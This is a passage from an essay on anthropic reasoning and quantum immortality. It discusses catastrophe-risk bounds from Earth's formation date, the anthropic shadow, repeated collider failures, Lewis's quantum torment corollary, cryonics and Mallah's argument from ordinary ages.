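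Tegmark and Bostrom estimate the risk using the date when the Earth formed, about 9.1 billion years after the Big Bang. If catastrophes happen at a constant average rate of one every τ years, a region survives for a time *t* with probability $e^{-t/\tau}$. If catastrophes were frequent, few regions would survive long enough to form planets late, so most observers would live on planets that formed earlier than ours. From an estimate of when habitable planets formed, Tegmark and Bostrom conclude that τ is more than 2.5 billion years at 95% confidence and more than 1.1 billion years at 99.9%. They then use a physics report's estimate that nature produces dangerous collisions at least 1,000 times as often as accelerators do to put the annual risk from accelerators below 10⁻¹².

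In *Planetary catastrophe risks cannot generally be inferred from the Earth's formation date*, Adrian Kent (2005) replies that if the rate of catastrophes is constant, a planet has the same chance of surviving its first 4.6 billion years whenever it formed. The formation date matters only for hazards that could also have stopped the planet from forming, which excludes asteroid impacts. This is right, but it weakens Tegmark and Bostrom's argument less than Kent suggests, because vacuum decay, the hazard for which they most needed the date, could have prevented the Earth from forming.

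Kent's objection to the accelerator figure is stronger. Under the most cautious assumptions, the physics report supports a factor of only 10, which would raise the limit to 10⁻¹⁰ a year. Kent also argues that even 10⁻¹² is not reassuringly small when the loss would include all future generations.

### The anthropic shadow

Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom (2010), in *Anthropic Shadow*, apply the selection effect to asteroids, supervolcanoes and other hazards that scientists estimate from past frequencies. They argue that those frequencies systematically understate the risk of events that could have prevented us from existing. In their main example, an eruption has a 50% chance of occurring in each period and humanity has a 10% chance of surviving it. Among periods that humanity survives, the proportion with an eruption is

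$$\frac{0.5 \times 0.1}{0.5 + 0.5 \times 0.1} = \frac{1}{11}.$$

The true probability is 5.5 times as high as the frequency that survivors should expect to find in the record.

Thomas (2024), in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, accepts the arithmetic but denies that survivors should multiply their estimate by 5.5. Survivors have two pieces of evidence, the low frequency of eruptions and the fact that anyone survived, and the correction uses only one. For example, a record of one eruption in eleven periods could reflect a true probability of 1/2 per period or one of 1/11. Given that humanity survived, the single eruption favours 1/2 by about 4 to 1. But humanity's chance of surviving all eleven periods is about 0.14% if the probability is 1/2 and 39% if it is 1/11, so survival favours 1/11 by about 280 to 1. Together, the two pieces of evidence favour 1/11 by about 72 to 1, the same ratio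 the frequency alone would give if eruptions had never threatened anyone.

The mistaken intuition comes from cases like a fishing net with six-inch holes. Someone who catches only big fish with it learns nothing about how many small fish are in the pond. Thomas replies that it depends on why the net has big holes. If someone designed it to catch every fish in the pond, the holes are good evidence that there are no small ones. Similarly, the existence of a late generation of humans is evidence against frequent fatal eruptions, because a world with them would probably not have produced such a generation.

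Thomas then imagines Jack, who lives on Earth after many generations of eruptions, and Jill, who lives on Mars and has never been at risk. Jill reads Earth's geological record and estimates the rate of eruptions from it. Nobody thinks she needs to correct for a selection effect, since she would have survived to record a fatal eruption. Jack knows everything she knows, except that he knows "I am Jack" and she knows "I am Jill". Thomas sees no reason why that difference should change Jack's estimate.

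After ten clicks, the experimenter is in much the same position as her assistant, who has no reason to move from 1%. They share all their evidence except for who each of them is. This comparison seems to be the best argument against the retrospective claim, since it doesn't require a theory of what happens to people when they branch. A defender of the claim would have to say that "I am the experimenter" favours many worlds even after both have taken her survival into account.

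Thomas makes the same criticism of Andrew Snyder-Beattie, Toby Ord and Michael Bonsall, who estimated humanity's natural extinction risk in 2019. Surviving for about 200,000 years is roughly a million times more likely if the annual risk is 1 in 100 million than if it is 7 in 100,000. They worried that this comparison could be misleading if a species takes a long time to evolve observers. In the extreme case where humans have only now become able to study their past, their correction makes every extinction rate equally well supported. Thomas objects that the correction assumes humans survived long enough to become observers, which is most of the evidence.

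On some views, a small selection effect may remain. In the comments on Rose's (2024) post *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, trammell considers a planet whose annual risk of extinction is equally likely to be 1/2 or 1/10. After it survives one year, credence in the higher risk should fall from 50% to 36%. Two leading principles about observers both give this result when there are at most two years and one planet. Under the self-sampling assumption, you reason as if you were a random member of the observers who exist. The self-indication assumption adds that worlds with more observers are more likely to be yours. Lukas Finnveden replies that with two planets, self-sampling gives 38.5% while self-indication still gives 36%. The difference is real, but 38.5% is still well below the 50% that would remain if survival were no evidence about the risk.

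### How many collider failures?

In September 2008, a malfunction delayed the first collisions at the Large Hadron Collider, a new particle accelerator. Some people had feared that it would destroy the Earth, and commenters on a blog suggested that it had failed because nobody could have observed it working. In *How Many LHC Failures Is Too Many?* (2008), the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky called the suggestion premature but asked how many failures would make it believable. Z. M. Davis worked out an answer in the comments. Suppose the odds against the collider being dangerous are a billion to one, and a safe collider fails one time in five. If a dangerous collider works, nobody is left to notice, so observers of a dangerous collider always see it fail. Each failure then multiplies the odds of danger by five, and thirteen failures make danger more likely than not.

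Two other commenters, simon and Benya Fallenstein, argued that even a hundred failures would be no evidence of danger. The machine has the same one-in-five chance of failing whether or not it would destroy the world if it worked. Under many worlds, it fails in the same measure of branches in both cases, and danger affects only what happens in the other branches. Davis's calculation leaves out the evidence from survival. People have a one-in-five chance of surviving an attempt to run a dangerous collider, which exactly cancels the factor of five he assigns to the failure.

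Yudkowsky answered that he was using self-sampling without self-indication, and added, "I know it's wrong but I don't have any better approach to take." He was assuming that survival should not change a person's credence that the collider is dangerous. By Bayes' rule, this implies that survival is just as likely if the collider is dangerous as if it is safe, which is strange because a dangerous collider would destroy the world.

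A long run of collider failures would still need an explanation, but there are more ordinary ones than missing observers. A basic design flaw, as one commenter proposed, or a secret group of saboteurs, as another did, would make repeated failure likely. The second commenter thought saboteurs more probable than a collider that could destroy the world.

Yudkowsky also asked whether, after a hundred failures, people should keep the collider ready and try to fire it only after an act of nuclear terrorism or an economic crash. If firing it would destroy the world, the only survivors would be on branches where no such disaster had happened or where the collider had failed again. A commenter called Yvain imagined ten branches, with a terrorist attack on one of them. Firing the collider there would kill everyone on that branch without helping anyone on the other nine, so the average would improve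 only because the people on the attacked branch were dead.

### Twenty years of predicted destruction

O'Brien's story about the fusion reactors is a much more extreme version of the collider case. If vacuum decay were predicted to happen within five minutes on average, the chance of surviving twenty years would be less than 1 in 10^900,000.

Some characters in the story draw the obvious conclusion that the physics is wrong, but they lose the argument because nobody finds a better theory. Yet a result this improbable should be able to change anyone's mind about a physical theory. If the inhabitants' evidence is "we survived", it overwhelmingly favours the hypothesis that the physics contains some unknown error and the reactors are safe. They can keep their confidence in the physics only if they already accept the retrospective claim, so the story can't be used to support that claim.

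O'Brien uses the story mainly to defend the prospective claim, and he designs it to remove the usual reasons for refusing to play. Nobody is left to grieve, and the inhabitants can't stop, because shutting down the reactors at once would cause famine and war. He admits that the survivors-only attitude wins "not by having a better argument" but for economic, social and psychological reasons.

One objection is that these people are freak observers with misleading evidence. O'Brien replies that we may be the ones in a poor position to judge, since we have never lived through anything like what they have. He also appeals to one of Wallace's axioms, which requires a rational person's preferences to be consistent over time. Anyone who begins in terror and later comes to expect survival has violated it. But he concedes that the axiom may not clearly settle this case, because nearly all of that person's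 successors are dead and have no preferences.

The story is less persuasive if we ask what the inhabitants should expect in the next five minutes. If the reactors are safe, the inhabitants should expect to survive, even under a collapse theory. If the reactors are as dangerous as the physicists say, twenty years of luck doesn't change what happens next, and within five minutes the inhabitants will die in branches with about 63% of the remaining measure. A long quiet record normally justifies confidence because it suggests that the danger is small, but O'Brien has stipulated that here it isn't.

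## Does the argument extend to ordinary death?

Tegmark's gun either kills the experimenter at once or leaves her unharmed. Illnesses and road accidents don't work that way, so extending the argument to every cause of death requires three more premises. Every danger has to leave some branch on which the person survives. Dying has to be all or nothing, so that each branch either contains a living successor or doesn't. And the successor has to count as the same person even if she is badly damaged or very far away. O'Brien's defence of the prospective claim in *The Costs of Rejecting Quantum Immortality* doesn't support this extension, because it deals only with idealised cases of instant death.

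David Lewis thought the extension did follow from many worlds. "One surviving branch is good enough," he wrote to Peter Lewis in 2001. He had held the core idea since about 1960, when he read a science fiction story about a company that claimed to sell travel by matter transmitter. The University of Manchester's *David Lewis and Science Fiction* recounts that the company really duplicated its customers and killed the originals, and that Lewis felt this wasn't very wicked as long as it was painless.

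Lewis's lecture that year ended with what he called a terrifying corollary. Bruce quotes him as saying that if the wave function never collapses, we should mostly expect "cumulative deterioration that stops just short of death". Lewis compared this to the fate of the Struldbruggs in *Gulliver's Travels*, who grow older and frailer for ever. The corollary follows because the survivors-only rule includes every survivor, whatever her condition, and weights them by measure. When a truck hits a pedestrian, a freak movement of molecules that barely saves her life is far more likely than one that leaves her unhurt. Most of the surviving measure therefore belongs to injured people, who face the next danger in a worse state.

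### Does every danger leave a survivor?

According to Bruce, there is always some way to survive. One extra photon on the pedestrian's retina could alert her to the truck. If it still hits her, the molecules of her body could, by a freak chance, all accelerate together so that nothing tears.

LessWrong commenters debated this in response to Furcas's (2012) post *If MWI is correct, should we expect to experience Quantum Torment?* Pragmatist denied that quantum immortality follows from many worlds, because branching happens when a process magnifies a microscopic superposition into a large one, and not every physical process does that. The_Duck replied that large warm objects branch constantly and that small differences grow, so for any death there is another branch where it doesn't happen. For example, the bus that kills you in this branch is running late in one that split off a year ago.

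The_Duck is probably right about the branching, but the example hurts the argument more than it helps. The woman whose bus is late is in a branch that split from the victim's a year earlier. They share a past, but she isn't a successor of the woman standing in front of the bus, and she doesn't remember stepping into the road. A successor has to come from a branch that splits off after that step, and by then it may take something like Bruce's molecules to save her.

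### Deaths that take time

Tegmark doesn't expect to be immortal, because ordinary deaths don't meet the conditions of his experiment. Bruce reprints three criteria from Tegmark's website. The random event must be quantum, so that the experimenter really enters a superposition of alive and dead. The other two are already built into the quantum gun, which must act before she can notice the result and must kill her rather than just injure her.

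Bruce doubts that requiring a quantum event rules out many ordinary dangers. Chaotic systems amplify quantum differences so quickly that even the tumbling balls in a lottery machine end up in different places on different branches. However, few real dangers are sure to kill rather than injure. Suppose one shot in a hundred from the quantum gun wounded the experimenter instead of killing her, and that she then stopped. After ten pulls, unhurt survivors would have a measure of 1/1,024, or about 0.1%, and wounded survivors about 1%. Under the survivors-only rule, she should therefore expect to be wounded, at odds of about ten to one.

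Tegmark's main point is that dying is gradual. He once worried that he should expect to become "the oldest guy on the planet", as he put it in a note that Mallah quotes. He then decided that self-awareness fades as brain cells give out, making the end an anticlimax, like the death of an amoeba. Similarly, Wallace argues that consciousness is spread across large groups of neurons, so even in a sudden accident one part of the brain can briefly outlast another, and what remains dwindles until there is practically nothing left.

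Imagine a patient who will die overnight on branches with 999/1,000 of the measure and recover on the rest. If death were instantaneous, then under the survivors-only rule she should expect to recover. But if she fades gradually, nearly all the measure at midnight still contains a living successor, who is drowsy and getting worse. The rule excludes none of these branches yet, so she should expect to be fading with a probability of 999/1,000. Under the rule she should never expect to lose the last trace of consciousness, but with so little left, she could hardly notice that it remained.

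Mallah objects that fading is irrelevant, since people are mortal because the alert branches keep losing measure. That is true, but Tegmark uses fading to show that even someone who accepts the survivors-only rule needn't expect to live for ever.

Tegmark's reassurance has a more serious problem. At midnight the patient has faded on most branches, but by morning she is alive only on the branches where she recovered. If she applies the rule to the morning instead, she should expect to recover. So Tegmark's reply works only if she has to apply the rule one moment at a time.

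Aguirre points out in *Cosmological Koans* that if losing consciousness were all or nothing, the reasoning behind quantum suicide would imply that nobody could fall asleep or go under anaesthetic, because nobody can observe being unconscious. Since people do fall asleep, Aguirre concludes that awareness in these states is greatly reduced but not abolished, and that in most deaths, even ones that look sudden, a person would slip into the same kind of reduced state rather than stay awake by a miracle.

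The LessWrong post *Timeless Quantum Immortality* instead argues that a person can fall asleep because she later observes herself awake. This explains sleep well, but only by skipping ahead to the next time she is conscious. By the same reasoning, a dying patient would skip ahead to the morning on which she has recovered. A believer in quantum immortality can therefore explain sleep in two ways that give opposite answers about death, and quantum mechanics doesn't determine which is right.

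Another LessWrong commenter argued that "you survive" isn't a well-defined event, and so has no well-defined probability, because there is no sharp line between an almost extinct mind and no mind at all. Someone replied that the same problem arises in a single universe if minds can be copied, since nobody can say exactly how long a copy must live before killing it is murder. The vagueness matters more here than it usually does with a word like "bald", because the patient's chance of recovery depends on where the line is drawn. If even the faintest consciousness counts as a successor, her chance is 1/1,000, and if it doesn't, her chance is 1.

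### Would survivors suffer for ever?

Aranyosi (2012), in *Should we fear quantum torment?*, grants Lewis's premises but argues that the terrifying corollary doesn't follow. In a passage *Forever and Again* quotes at length, he says the corollary requires a person to stay conscious, not merely alive. Lewis considers the branching just before death, but Aranyosi thinks the branching that matters comes earlier, just before a person loses consciousness. On his view, a pedestrian should expect a truck to miss her or not to hit her very hard. She shouldn't expect to be hit and barely live, because she would be unconscious on most such branches.

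Aranyosi's second possibility is the "Momentary Life", in which a person lives for ever but is unconscious except for a few extremely short moments. These moments may hurt, but damaged brains suffer less, and people who emerge from a coma generally don't remember it. Aranyosi can't say which of the two outcomes has more measure, but he is confident that together they have far more than endless torment.

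This is convincing for accidents and brain injuries, but less so for conditions that leave the mind clear. Turchin lists several, including cancer, paralysis and depression. A person can be in pain for years without coming close to unconsciousness.

The commenters on Furcas's post divided along similar lines. ArisKatsaris argued that Furcas's position was inconsistent, because a mind reduced to almost nothing will also have lost its capacity for suffering and boredom. TAG replied that a branch with almost no measure can contain a perfectly alert mind. ArisKatsaris is right about a failing brain, and TAG is right about a healthy brain in a failing body, which is the case that should worry a believer in quantum immortality.

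Others thought the question gave too much weight to tiny branches. Wedrifid recommended adding up the amplitude and concluding that a person who survives only in such branches is "almost entirely dead". Furcas accepted that description of the world but still cared about what he would actually experience. Facts about illness won't settle this disagreement, which is again between the all-branches rule and the survivors-only rule.

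However, Lewis's corollary has a weakness even under the survivors-only rule. Staying barely alive requires repeated luck. Suppose a failing body has a 1 in 1,000 chance of lasting each extra day. After six days, the measure of the branches where it is still failing has shrunk by a factor of 10¹⁸. A lucky, permanent cure would then account for more of the survivors if its probability were greater than 1 in 10¹⁸, and this threshold falls by another factor of 1,000 each day. Deutsch made a similar point when someone asked him at a seminar whether he feared becoming a Struldbrugg. According to Bruce, he said that in the vast majority of worlds where he lives extremely long, he does so in reasonable health because medicine has advanced.

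Bruce isn't entirely reassured, because many people already live past the point where life is worth living, and the existence of happy worlds elsewhere doesn't settle what he will feel after the truck hits him. His worry is reasonable in the short term. The comparison with a cure suggests that eternal deterioration is unlikely, but it allows for a week of suffering, and it gives little reason to rule out a stable, painful condition that he could survive without an unlikely event every day.

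Lenart (2019), in *Why We Shouldn't Pity Schrödinger's Kitty*, tries to remove the miserable branches by appealing to personal identity. He combines Lewis's view that a person is a whole extended over time with Robert Nozick's theory that the later person who counts as you is whoever continues you most closely. On this account, most people's histories do not include the tiny expectation of eternal misery. This may reassure someone who is afraid for herself. But if the miserable branches exist, someone who remembers her childhood is suffering on them, whether or not that person counts as her under a theory of identity.

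### Immortality without quantum mechanics

Turchin argues in *Forever and Again* that immortality doesn't require many worlds, because a big enough reality must repeat itself, and some of the repetitions will match your life up to the moment of your death and then differ, so that you live. The idea of repetition is much older. Heinrich Heine reasoned in the nineteenth century that a finite number of atoms, given infinite time, must fall into the same arrangements again.

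He defines immortality in terms of observer-moments, the shortest periods of experience. A person is immortal if every one of her observer-moments has at least one successor somewhere. Two conditions are enough to guarantee this. The universe must be so large and varied that it contains a continuation of every state she can be in, and a continuation must count as her even if nothing connects it to her present body. Turchin sets out how the answer depends on both conditions:

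| What makes someone you | Many worlds is true | The universe is vast, without many worlds | Only the visible universe exists |
|---|---|---|---|
| Having the same information in your mind | Immortal | Immortal | Mortal |
| A causal link to your earlier states | Immortal | Mortal | Mortal |
| Nothing, because all minds are one | Immortal | Immortal | Immortal |

Turchin also posted a version of this table on LessWrong, in a map of the possible positions. He puts the probability of some kind of immortality at about 50%. Six of the nine boxes are marked "immortal", but he admits that numbers drawn from the table are arbitrary, and counting boxes doesn't show which row or column is true.

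The case for a vast universe is respectable. If cosmic inflation produced an infinite space with every possible starting condition, then by Tegmark's estimate there is an exact copy of you about $10^{10^{29}}$ metres away. The number of possible minds also seems to be finite. Turchin uses an estimate that a person's conscious memories amount to 2.5 gigabytes, which allows roughly $10^{10^{10}}$ different minds, and an infinite universe would contain all of them.

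Turchin goes further and says that the universe needn't be infinite, only very large. This seems hasty. If a finite universe held a billion copies of the experimenter, each using her own gun, the last would probably be dead after about thirty pulls. More copies would only delay this. He could reply that a life might loop back to an earlier moment instead of continuing, a possibility he allows, but few people would call a loop of a few seconds immortality.

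The identity condition is harder to accept. Turchin compares it to Parfit's teleporter, which scans a traveller on Earth, destroys her and builds a copy on Mars. He says anyone willing to use the teleporter should accept a distant copy as her own survival, because the only difference is that nobody has to send the data. But that difference matters to many people, since the copy on Mars exists because the machine scanned the traveller, while the distant copy would exist whatever happened to her. Mallah imagines that one copy of Bob lived in the distant past and a million more later evolved on other planets. If consciousness passed from the first Bob to the later ones, the million together would have only as much of it as one man. It is more natural to say that there are now a million Bobs, and that there is one fewer when one of them dies.

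### The merging reply

Mallah makes the familiar objection that measure falls with every death. Turchin's unusual reply is a thought experiment about two women, both called Alice, whose memories are identical except that one had a green cup as a child and the other a yellow one. If dementia makes both forget the cup, they have exactly the same mind. On the view that people are information, there is now one Alice with twice the measure, so if one of the two bodies dies, her measure only falls back to what each Alice had before.

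Forgetting one bit of information doubles the measure, and forgetting a thousand multiplies it by about 10³⁰⁰, enough to make up for a thousand pulls of the trigger. Minds become simpler as they approach death, so Turchin thinks merging could make up for the losses. But the reply implies that people could increase their share of the universe by forgetting things, which he calls absurd, and he considers it unclear whether timelines merge this way under many worlds.

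A simpler objection is that there were two conscious women before the Alices forgot the cup, and there are still two afterwards. Counting them as one person with double measure doesn't change the total, which still falls by half when one of them dies. The merged mind also keeps less and less of what made either woman herself. Yudkowsky warned in his comments on Furcas's post that a dying person whose experience has lost enough detail may merge with many other dying people, so that anyone who later wanted to rescue her could only rescue the whole group.

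### Ageing and cryonics

Turchin thinks that, without intervention, multiverse immortality leads to a long and miserable old age, and that the sensible response is to improve the most likely ways of surviving. One is living long enough to benefit from treatments for ageing. Another is cryonics, which preserves people at very low temperatures after death in the hope that future medicine can revive them.

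He gives cryonics a 0.1% chance of working and puts his chance of living to 2100 without it at one in a million. If he signs up, cryonics accounts for about 99.9% of the measure on which he is alive in 2100. By the survivors-only rule, he should expect cryonics to work. Since he is only 50% confident in that kind of immortality, he puts his chance of revival at about 50%, or 500 times the original 0.1%.

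All of that increase comes from the rule. Cryonics still works in 0.1% of the measure, whether or not the customer has heard of many worlds, and Turchin concedes that anyone who wants their friends to survive has to improve the technology. Yudkowsky recommended cryonics to Furcas for a more modest reason, which was that it should connect a person's last moments to a much larger measure of good futures than the freakish survivals Furcas feared. That argument works only if cryonics has a decent chance of working.

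### Why are we not much older?

If people live for ever, it seems odd that we and everybody we meet are of ordinary age. Mallah argues that an endless life would contain infinitely more experience after the age of, say, 120 than before it, so the chance of finding yourself within a normal lifespan would be zero. Since we do find ourselves there, he concludes that we aren't immortal. He admits that immortals who reasoned this way in their youth would all be wrong, but thinks the method is still more reliable than any theory in physics, because it has no chance of failing when measured over the whole of their lives.

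The argument works only if measure doesn't shrink too fast. Suppose a person has full measure until 80, and that it then halves every year for ever. The years after 80 add up to

$$\tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{1}{4} + \tfrac{1}{8} + \dots = 1$$

full year, against 80 before. Her life has no end, yet only 1/81 of it by measure, or about 1.2%, comes after her eightieth birthday. An ordinary age is just what she should expect. Mallah accepts that a shrinking tail of this kind fits the evidence, but he denies that it is immortality "in any meaningful sense". The LessWrong post *Looking for answers about quantum immortality* draws the same picture to comfort its reader: moments in the far future exist, but they are "extremely thin", and most of your life is the ordinary part.

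A believer can also question how Mallah uses her age. She already knows that she is thirty, as every immortal is at some point, and she wants to know what comes next, so she isn't a random sample from her own life. Turchin makes this reply to a related argument by Paul Almond, and it seems to be the best available. Mallah still has a good case against anyone who thinks that consciousness passes undiminished into the surviving branches, but not against someone who accepts that measure shrinks and applies the survivors-only rule anyway.

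Turchin suggests that anyone who wants to test the idea should wait. The oldest person on record died at 122, and people over a hundred typically have about a year left, so he thinks that someone who reached 140 would have evidence of a much larger reality. But her neighbours would have the same evidence. They would suspect a new drug, unusual genes or a mistake on her birth certificate, and she would have no better reason than they would to prefer another explanation.
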